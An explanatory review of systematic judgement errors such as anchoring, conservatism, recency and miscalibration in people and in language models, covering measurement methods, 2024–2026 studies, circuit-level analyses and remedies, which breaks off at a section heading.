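# Systematic judgement errors in AI systems and in the people who oversee them

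## What a systematic judgement error is and how it is measured

A systematic judgement error, or bias, is an error that goes in the same direction on average, relative to a stated norm. Psychologists have documented many such errors in people since the 1960s. People stay too close to a number they happened to see, revise their opinions too little when they get new evidence, and sometimes give the last piece of evidence too much weight. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They test these models because the models now forecast events, estimate quantities and recommend decisions.

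The people who use AI models are often responsible for catching the models' mistakes. An overseer with the same bias as the model will tend to approve its errors, and one with the opposite bias may change answers that were right. Finding out which happens requires measures that apply equally to people and models. Most of these measures come from older experiments on people.

### Bias, noise and ignorance

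*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

Both medians fall far below the true value, which is a bias measured against a known answer. The ascending group also guessed lower than the descending group, although the two products are equal, and this error can be detected without knowing the true value. Students within each group will also have differed from one another, and to the extent that those differences have no consistent direction, they are noise.

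Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. Their average is 80, so the bias is −20. The variance around that average is 50. The mean squared error is 450, which is the square of the bias (400) plus the variance (50), and this relationship holds for any set of estimates of one quantity. Averaging the answers of many more people like these would remove nearly all of the error due to variance but leave the error due to bias unchanged.

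Ignorance also differs from bias. Someone who knows nothing about a quantity will usually misjudge it, perhaps by a wide margin, but without leaning either way. On a single question, however, ignorance can look like bias, since a whole group may have read the same outdated figure. Researchers can separate the two in two ways. They can ask about many unrelated quantities, so that particular false beliefs tend to cancel out. Or they can assign people to groups at random and give each group a different version of one question. The groups then know equally little, so a consistent gap between their answers must come from the version.

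### Why a claim of bias needs a norm

The blackboard experiment involves two norms: the true value and the consistency of answers to equivalent questions. The true value is the most direct standard, but it is often unavailable when the judgement has to be made. An outcome is also limited evidence about a single forecast, because a forecast of 70% could still have been right if the event does not happen.

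Bayes' rule is a third norm, for changes of belief. It gives the belief a person should hold after seeing evidence, if the starting belief and the strength of the evidence are known. Experimenters can fix both in a laboratory. In ordinary life people have to judge the strength of the evidence, so someone who changes their belief less than an observer expects may trust the source less than the observer does.

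Testing for consistency requires the least information. If two versions of a question differ only in something irrelevant, the answers should agree, and a researcher can check this even when nobody knows the right answer. But a consistent judge can still be badly wrong. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a gambler who believes that tails becomes more likely after each run of heads. His probabilities may be perfectly consistent with one another, but they are still wrong because each toss is independent of the ones before it. An inconsistency also does not show which of the two answers is mistaken.

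### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects whose starting number was 10, and 45 among those whose starting number was 65. A number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so it should not have affected the estimates.

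The anchoring index measures the effect as the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. Here that is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors had no influence, and an index of 1 that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, it is better to calculate the ratio using the logarithms of the estimates and anchors. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which suggests that the subjects were not merely careless.

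The cause of anchoring is less settled. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too early. If so, people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier) tested that prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. In the two studies that departed from the classical procedure, anchoring disappeared entirely. The definition above therefore covers only the pull toward the anchor, not its cause.

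### Conservatism

Conservatism means revising a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. The psychologist Ward Edwards studied it with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other holds 30% red and 70% blue, and the experimenter picks a bag at random. Someone then draws twelve chips from it, replacing each before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Participants estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

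Bayes' rule is easiest to apply using odds. The odds start at 1 to 1. Each red chip multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blues cancel four of the reds, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of about 0.97.

People typically gave far lower answers. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, concluded from the research that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the Bayesian figure, but by too little. He roughly estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one should. Counting each chip in the bag problem as a half to a fifth of a chip lowers the answer to between 0.84 and 0.66.

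The size of the shortfall depends on the task. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments that varied the starting probabilities, the amount of data, the strength of each datum, the payoffs and the form of the response. The starting probabilities and the amount of data made no difference to conservatism, but weaker data reduced it. In the bag example, people should therefore come closer to Bayes' rule when the two mixtures are nearly alike and each chip is weak evidence.

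People sometimes react too much to evidence. Tversky and Kahneman also described an experiment in which subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession. Subjects put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether the group contained 70% engineers or 30%. With no sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. The irrelevant sketch changed their estimates when it should have had no effect, whereas in the chips task people change their estimates too little. Conservatism describes how people behave in a certain kind of task, and it cannot be assumed to hold in others.

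### Recency

Recency bias means giving the latest evidence more weight than the norm allows. In the chip example, a red chip should count as much at the start of the sequence as at the end, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. When the thing being estimated changes over time, as prices and infection rates do, newer data should often get more weight, and only weight beyond that is bias.

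Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out the best-known account of such order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person adjusts their current degree of belief as each item of evidence arrives. An unfavourable item lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a favourable item raises a weak belief more than a strong one. Suppose, as a simplified case, that belief starts at 0.5, a favourable item closes half the distance to 1, and an unfavourable item closes half the distance to 0. If the favourable item comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The same two items therefore leave belief above 0.5 if the favourable one comes last and below 0.5 if the unfavourable one does.

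Two favourable items, by contrast, lead to 0.875 in either order. The model thus predicts recency when people judge mixed evidence step by step, and no order effect when all the evidence points one way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied an earlier version of the model to auditors, whose work is largely taking in evidence one piece at a time. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) later tested the model and found significant recency with mixed evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart, as the model predicts, and it persisted after training meant to help subjects understand the task.

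Averaging can produce both conservatism, where a judge revises a belief too little, and recency, where a judge revises it too much in response to the last item. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, attributed conservatism to an adjustment strategy that resembles averaging, and found strong recency in the same task. If one red chip supports the mostly red bag with a probability of 0.7, and so does a second red chip taken alone, someone who averages the two stays at 0.7, while Bayes' rule gives 0.84. If each new item takes a fixed share of a running average, the weight of earlier items shrinks with every step. A study that records only the final belief may therefore report conservatism or recency, depending on which items came last.

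### Signed error, calibration and the Brier score

Many judgements are stated as probabilities, which need their own measures. The signed error of a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors, so a lower score is better.

Suppose that four forecasters each judge the same four events, of which the first two happen and the last two do not.

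| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Mean signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | +0.20 | 0.29 |
| Too low | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Scattered | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Always even | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Three of the forecasters have a Brier score of 0.29. One overstates the chances, one understates them, and one errs equally in both directions. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so the score is the same for all three, although each would need a different correction. Four events are too few to establish anything about a real forecaster, and the pattern would have to hold over a long run. In oversight, the direction of an error is also needed to measure pass-through, which is the share of an error induced in a model's output that reappears in the overseer's final judgement.

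Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated in this example because half of the events happen, but those forecasts don't help distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

A mean signed error can mislead too. A forecaster might put ten events at 60% and ten at 40%, and then nine of the first group and one of the second happen. The errors of −30 and +30 percentage points cancel, so the mean is zero. Yet this forecaster is hedging, which means stating probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. Comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies within each group reveals the problem, as does counting errors by whether they lie toward 50% or away from it.

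Calibration also depends on how someone asks the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to give values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the true figure had a 10% chance of falling beyond each value. The group was overconfident, since the true figure fell beyond its values 24% of the time. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds directly. This group was too cautious, since events to which it gave an average probability of 34% occurred 26% of the time. The two procedures are formally equivalent, so whether a study finds overconfidence or caution depends partly on its method of asking.

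### What a bias rate shows about a language model

Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, much of it written by people. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, feedback or rewards. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) considered it likely that human biases enter models through training. Finding a bias in a model does not by itself show which phase produced it.

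In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight such biases to see how common they are. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, then filled each template in 25 ways and phrased every result at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. Some models answered the whole set at several temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words), which brought the total to about 2.8 million responses. A program then identified which answer option each free-text response favoured and classed the response as biased, unbiased or unrelated.

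The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters. Each figure is an average over the eight biases, and rates for individual biases differed widely. For o4-mini, the rate was 1.8% on availability (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind) and 34.4% on overattribution (blaming a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain). The newest models tested, including o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025, so none of these rates describes the systems of late 2026.

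The rate measures how often a model chose the option that the researchers had marked as biased, not how often the bias caused the choice. In one of the paper's examples, the choice is between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and a surgeon with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, since 11% mortality means 89% success. But a model might also choose the second surgeon because it tends to pick the last option, or because it answers more or less at random. A control version would state both figures as success rates, 89% and 83%, in the same order. The framing effect is the difference between the error rates in the two versions, but Knipper and colleagues had no control version.

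Guessing affects the measured bias rate most in the weakest models. If one option is marked as biased, random guessing would select it 50% of the time on a two-option question and about 33% of the time on a three-option question. A tiny model's rate of 57.3% may therefore include a good deal of noise and failure to understand the question. Such errors would tend to cancel out in a signed measure, but they can only add to a count of biased answers.

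Some items also lack a clear norm. In another of the paper's examples, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and taking the certain 100 counts as bias. But someone may consistently prefer a safe payoff to a risky one. To show an inconsistency, the test would need a second version of the choice that describes the same final outcomes differently.

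Comparisons within the battery are more informative than the overall rates because they hold the scenario fixed. Averaged over all models, the rate of biased answers on availability fell from 27.8% with the least detailed prompts to 12.9% at the fourth level of detail. On overattribution, it rose from 33.3% at the first level to 47.7% at the third. The added wording changed the answers in opposite directions for the two biases, but the more detailed prompts also asked for careful and objective answers, so the level of detail was not the only difference between them.

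Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers, all available by 2024, for 30 biases. They used 30,000 pairs of prompts, each with a control and a treatment version. In the anchoring test, a manager has to allocate a budget, and the model picks a level from 0% to 100%. The control prompt asks only for the level, while the treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, for example, 87%. The score is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance, so it runs from −1 to 1. If the anchor is the reference, a model that chose 50% in the control version and 70% in the treatment version would score (37 − 17) / 37, or 0.54. A model that ignored the anchor and varied only between runs would average about zero.

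This method produced evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models. The evidence is stronger than a raw rate because each answer has its own comparison. However, unlike a spin of the wheel of fortune, which nobody could mistake for information, the anchoring test's question about exceeding 87% might reasonably suggest to a manager, or to a model, that a figure of that size is under discussion.

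## Anchoring in language models' numerical estimates

People rarely put a number in a prompt without a reason, so the numbers used in much of the research on anchoring in language models, like the 87% in the budget test, might be informative. One way to address this is to show a model the same number twice, once described as irrelevant and once as credible, and compare the effects.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested multi-estimate elicitation on five models in October and November 2026. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Gemini ran at both low and high reasoning effort, making six configurations in total. Jhang preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

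### Why a credible number is evidence

Suppose someone half remembers that a bridge is 300 metres long, and a reference book gives 450. They should move their estimate toward 450 by an amount that depends on how reliable the book is compared with their memory. If the errors of both are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule gives the book a weight of v / (v + s), where v is the variance of the person's uncertainty and s is the variance of the book's errors. With equal variances the weight is one half. It is zero if the person knows the length exactly, and it approaches one as their uncertainty grows.

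When a model moves its estimate halfway toward a credible number, the adjustment could be exactly right or badly wrong. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how much the model already knew and how reliable it should have considered the source. The influence of a number from a random-number generator is easier to judge, because the number deserves no weight regardless of what the model already knew, so any consistent shift toward it is an error.

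*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities, with 150 to 160 items in each condition. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on the invented ones, compared with roughly 0.49 for people. Naming the anchoring paradigm in the prompt did not reduce the effect. Even with an index near 1, using the anchor as the estimate is arguably rational for invented quantities, because nobody can know their size and the anchor was the only information in the prompt. Many prompts fall between general-knowledge questions and questions about invented quantities.

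According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how they enter the prompt.

### The log anchoring index

Jhang used 50 questions with known, positive numerical answers. Thirty came from SynAnchors, a dataset that Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, and Jhang wrote the other twenty. Jhang discarded 24 of the 60 SynAnchors questions considered, 19 of them because they had no factual answer against which to measure an error. Those 19 concerned matters such as personal preferences, bargaining and compensation.

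The high anchor for each question was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and the model had to indicate whether the answer was higher or lower. Another version attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source", and a third had no anchor. Every prompt went to the model in a separate call, so no answer could influence the next.

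Jhang measured the pull with a logarithmic form of the anchoring index:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

In an invented example, a bridge is 300 metres long and the anchors are 450 and 200, so the denominator is ln(450/200), or 0.811. If a model estimates 330 metres after the generator produces 450, and 280 after it produces 200, the numerator is ln(330/280), or 0.164, and the index is 0.164 / 0.811, or 0.20. If the prompt instead attributes the numbers to a reliable source, the model might estimate 400 and 225 metres, which gives a numerator of 0.575 and an index of 0.71. Jhang calls the difference between the two indices, here 0.51, source selectivity. It measures how much more a model responds to a number when the prompt attributes it to a reliable source.

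Both indices would be 0 if the model gave the correct length, 300, each time. A selectivity of 0 can therefore mean either that random and credible numbers influence a model equally, or that neither influences it because it can already produce the correct answer. The "reliable" numbers were always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so relying on them made a model less accurate.

### What the five models did

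The table shows the average index for each configuration when it had to give a single estimate, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column, from a pilot with ten other questions, shows the share of 20 unanchored estimates that counted as evidence that the model already knew the answer.

| Configuration | Random-number generator | Reliable source | Answers known in pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 80% |
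| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 15% |

Random numbers had almost no effect on the three commercial models, whereas the median estimates of the people shown a spinning wheel of fortune give a log index of about 0.31. When the same numbers came from a reliable source, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved almost halfway toward them, so the source affected their estimates.

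It is harder to tell whether the models moved too far toward the reliable source. In the pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol knew about as many answers as Gemini at high effort, which barely moved toward that source. If the main questions were similar, GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes gave up a correct answer for a wrong one because the prompt called the source reliable. People can make the same mistake when they trust a good encyclopedia over their own memory, but trusting it is usually the right choice.

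The results for the two open models are nearly uninformative. An index of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B would mean that its estimates differed by about as much as the random anchors did, but the interval runs from below zero to above 2. This is partly because each condition had one main answer per question and the anchors differed by a factor of only 2.25. When a model that is guessing answers 100 in one call and 1,000 in the next, the index for that question is 2.84 if the larger answer followed the high anchor and −2.84 if it followed the low one. A few such questions can dominate an average over fifty.

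Jhang treated only three of the anchoring tests as confirmatory, and none detected an effect. One tested whether random numbers pulled Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates toward them, another tested the same for gpt-oss-120b, and the third tested whether asking Claude for several estimates changed the pull. The other tests weren't confirmatory because GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini had answered too many pilot questions correctly for their tests to be informative, simulations based on the pilot ruled out most of the rest, and Qwen3-8B was included only as a descriptive benchmark.

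Jhang detected no anchoring effect in either model, but only the result for Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes a large effect on these questions unlikely. The interval for that model ends at 0.097, just under the 0.10 that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The data for gpt-oss-120b are compatible with both no anchoring and nearly complete anchoring.

### Whether stronger models anchor less

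Huang and colleagues tested 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations and instructed the seller models to exploit anchoring. The models were susceptible to anchoring, as people are, but reasoning models were less so.

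In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and concluded that stronger models are consistently biased by anchors. They asked each model the same question with either a high or a low number as a hint. They counted the answers as biased if those given with the high hint were significantly higher than those given with the low hint.

That criterion measures how reliably an anchor shifts a model's estimates, whereas an anchoring index measures how far. Stronger models often give steadier answers, which makes a small shift easier to detect. In an extreme example from Jhang's results, the interval for Gemini at high effort excludes zero although its index is only 0.03, while the interval for Qwen3-8B includes zero at an index of 0.95. A significance test would count only Gemini as biased. Stronger models' bias could therefore be both more consistent,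 as Lou and Sun found, and smaller, as Huang and colleagues found.

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) examined several versions of Llama and Qwen. They found that the more confident a model was before seeing an anchor, the less the anchor affected its estimate, whether or not its answer was correct. High anchors also had a stronger effect than low ones.

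A larger model will usually be more confident about ordinary facts because it has learned more of them, and it may be less affected by anchors for that reason alone. The results for gpt-oss-120B fit this explanation, since its index varied across almost the whole range depending on whether the quantities were known or invented. Testing whether stronger models are inherently less susceptible would require questions on which strong and weak models are equally uncertain. The commercial models in Jhang's study had learned most of the pilot answers, so their low indices cannot resolve this question.

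Studies with more practical tasks do not show a steady decline either. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* compared five models in a pricing scenario, running each model 20 times under each of two conditions. The anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5, and the other three models gave the same answer every time. Their consistency is weak evidence of immunity to anchoring, because 20 identical answers to one scenario provide little more information than a single answer.

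*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models on scoring work after they saw metadata that included an earlier score. Seven gave lower scores than they did without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores shifted most in absolute terms, by 0.706 points. Relative to the spread of scores, Llama-3.2-3B (the smallest Llama model tested) and GPT-4.1 shifted most. Llama-3.3-70B's scores barely changed. Neither size nor general ability predicts well how much a model's scores shift.

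The shift in this experiment cannot be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the prompt also presented the task as a revision and added other metadata. An earlier score also has some value as evidence, since it may reflect a competent judgement. An opening price in a negotiation is likewise some evidence of what the seller might accept. A strong model that responds to such numbers could be reasoning well, although a judge meant to give an independent second opinion should still ignore the earlier score.

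### Tracing the anchor through the model

All of these experiments compare answers. Some researchers have tried to find out how an anchor changes the calculation that produces the answer, using three methods that go progressively deeper into the model.

The least invasive method attributes a change in the output to parts of the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, so a researcher can measure how much more likely a given number becomes even if the model would not have chosen it. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) divided prompts into fields, one of which held the anchor, and calculated each field's Banzhaf value. This is the average change in the output's log probability when the field is added to each possible combination of the other fields.

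For example, with an anchor and two other fields, there are four such combinations: neither of the other fields, either one alone, or both. If adding the anchor raises the log probability of an answer by 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 in the four cases, its Banzhaf value is the average, 0.5, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 1.65. Averaging over combinations matters because an anchor may have little effect without the question that refers to it. Across six open models, Valencia-Clavijo found mostly positive anchoring effects that differed greatly in size. The method identifies which part of the prompt affects the answer, but not where in the network it acts.

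Activation patching tests where inside a model an anchor influences the answer. A model processes a prompt in successive layers, each of which produces intermediate numbers called activations. The researcher runs the model once with the anchor and once without, then repeats one run with some activations copied in from the other. If replacing the activations at one point moves the answer toward that of the other run, information about the anchor passes through that point. Huang and colleagues used this method and found anchoring effects in relatively shallow layers, which come early in the processing.

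In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman searched for whole circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce a given behaviour. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and one trained to follow instructions. They chose these small models from 2024 because the search requires full access to a model's internals.

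The researchers turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items with nine options, including the true value and both anchors. For one item, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed the anchor. A control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of Xs that the model would process as the same number of text units, so the two prompts differed only there. The researchers shuffled the options so that a preference for a particular letter would not look like anchoring.

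Low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it in all four models. The shift ranged from about 2% of the span between the options for the instruction-trained Llama with high anchors to 20% for the instruction-trained Qwen, also with high anchors.

To trace this effect, the researchers used m, the model's raw score for the correct option minus its raw score for the anchor option. A fall in m means the anchor option has gained on the correct one. In the base Qwen model, low anchors reduced m by 1.28 on average, which divides the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by about 3.6. In some cases, m follows the shift in the estimates only loosely. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for the base Llama with high anchors, but 0.18 for its instruction-trained version.

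Patching every connection separately would take too long, so Owusu and colleagues estimated the effect of patching each one. For each connection, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by m's sensitivity to that activation. They ranked the connections by the result and kept the highest-ranked ones as a candidate circuit.

The researchers then tested whether the candidate circuit mattered by running the model on the control prompt and replacing every activation outside the circuit with its value from the anchored prompt. If m stays near its control value, keeping the anchor out of the circuit's connections is enough to undo most of the anchor's effect. For example, if m is 2.0 with the control prompt, −0.3 when every activation comes from the anchored prompt, and 1.77 when only the circuit keeps its control values, the circuit recovers (1.77 + 0.3) / (2.0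 + 0.3), or 90%, of the gap.

The researchers repeated this for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upward, and summarised recovery as a score between 0 and 1. The best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the equivalent method for ranking whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend more on particular connections between components than on a few components that are biased as a whole.

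The routes for high and low anchors were nearly the same within each model, and a circuit found with one type of anchor worked well for the other. Earlier layers contributed more in the Llama family, and middle to late layers contributed more in the Qwen family. Huang and colleagues' finding that anchoring acts in shallow layers therefore does not hold for every model. Small circuits transferred less reliably between the base and instruction-trained versions of a model, so a correction aimed at one version's circuit might fail after further training.

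### Remedies

The simplest remedies change only the instructions. Lou and Sun told models to ignore the anchor and asked them to write out their reasoning first, but anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models. Huang and colleagues found that conventional remedies did not eliminate it, although reasoning helped somewhat. These results are compatible with reasoning models being less susceptible, since training a model to reason changes it more than asking an ordinary model to explain itself.

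Jhang tested a different remedy, asking the model for five estimates in one response, each weighted by how likely the model considered it, and then taking the weighted average. For example, in another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability of a statement as 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%. When asked directly for one estimate, the model answered 2%.

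For the anchoring questions, the average index changed as follows.

| Configuration | Random number: one estimate | Random number: five estimates | Reliable source: one estimate | Reliable source: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
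| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

Asking for five estimates did not consistently reduce the pull of random numbers. Qwen3-8B showed a large but uncertain drop, with an interval running from a fall of 1.99 to a rise of 0.77. The commercial models showed almost no pull to begin with. The pull of the reliable source rose in all six configurations, although the interval for the change includes zero in three of them.

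For the two open models, the clearer change was a drop in noise. Averaging five estimates narrowed the interval for the random-number index to about half its width for Qwen3-8B and to about a fifth for gpt-oss-120b. The index for gpt-oss-120b was then 0.20, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.42, so the reduced noise may have revealed a modest pull toward the anchor. Averaging could not remove such a pull, because the model produced all five estimates after seeing the same anchor.

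The same format made some other judgements worse. In one task, Jhang told the models that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. gpt-oss-120b fell short by an average of 7.2 percentage points when it gave a single estimate and 17.9 when it gave five weighted estimates. This was the only one of the study's 45 preregistered tests on the main models in which the effect clearly exceeded the minimum size of interest. Averaging probably contributed, because a weighted average falls below 100% unless every estimate with any weight is 100%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved, from 24.9 points short to 20.7, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

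In a later preregistered experiment with four models, again including Qwen3-8B, asking for weights unexpectedly increased the average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for unweighted estimates. Whether Jhang then used the weights or took a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so asking for weights evidently changed the models' estimates.

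A pilot with only four problems per condition tried an unusual response scale, on the idea that a model would be less likely to repeat a number from the prompt if it had to answer in different units. When GPT-4o mini gave its five estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the gap between its answers after high and low anchors fell from 3.27 to 0.87 percentage points. In a larger preregistered test without anchors, the shorter scale cut the share of responses that repeated a percentage in the prompt from 31% to under 1%, partly because answers on that scale cannot exceed 13. But the average error of the probabilities rose by 6.8 percentage points.

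## Overweighting of recent data in model forecasts

Extra weight on newer data is often justified, so a researcher can detect recency bias in a forecast only by knowing how much weight the latest value should get.

### Three kinds of recency

The word "recency" is used for three different errors. A forecaster may give too much weight to the last values of a series, for example by expecting one good month of sales to continue. A reader may give too much weight to whatever comes last in a prompt, even if it describes the earliest event. Someone comparing sources may trust the newest one too much, preferring a hasty article from this year to a careful study from last year.

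When a prompt lists monthly returns from oldest to newest, the latest return is also the last number in the prompt, so a model that gives it extra weight might be responding to its date or to its position. Listing the newest return first would separate the two explanations. Showing the series as a chart also helps, because the prompt then contains no list of numbers.

The forecasting experiments described next concern the last values of a series, and an experiment with simulated trials concerns the order of items in a prompt. None of them varied the date of a source. A researcher could test the effect of dates by giving a model two conflicting passages and then swapping their dates. The right weight for a newer source would depend on the subject, since a newer population count probably deserves more weight than an old one, while a newer account of a medieval battle may not.

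### A series with a known best forecast

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, solved the problem of the norm by generating the series themselves. They used an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before it:

x(t) = μ + ρx(t−1) + noise

Here μ is a constant and ρ is the persistence of the process. If ρ is 0, each value is unrelated to the last. If ρ is 1 and μ is 0, the series is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus new noise. Because the noise averages zero, the best forecast of the next value is μ plus ρ times the latest value.

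Suppose the mean is 0, so μ is also 0, ρ is 0.2, and the last value was 10. The correct forecast is 2, but a judge who perceives a persistence of 0.6 forecasts 6. This judge correctly expects the series to move back toward its mean, but by too little. Two steps ahead, the correct forecast is 0.4 and the judge's is 3.6.

The researcher can work out the judge's perceived persistence from the forecasts alone. If a judge forecasts 6 after a value of 10, −3 after −5 and 12 after 20, a straight line through these points has a slope of 0.6, which is the perceived persistence. Adding 5 to every forecast would raise the line without changing its slope, so the method separates recency from general optimism.

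*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the baseline experiment, in which about 207 people each saw 40 past values on a graph and then made forecasts in 40 rounds. They perceived more persistence in the values than there was, and the excess was largest when the actual persistence (ρ) was low.

A small excess at the lowest persistence need not be a bias, however. The participants had to infer ρ from a limited number of values, and an estimate from 40 values has a standard error of about 0.16 when ρ is 0. A Bayesian who beforehand considered every ρ between 0 and 1 equally likely would, on average, estimate it at roughly 0.14 when it was really 0. The judge who treats a ρ of 0.2 as 0.6 makes a much larger error than this uncertainty would explain on average.

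### The task with models from 2023 and 2024

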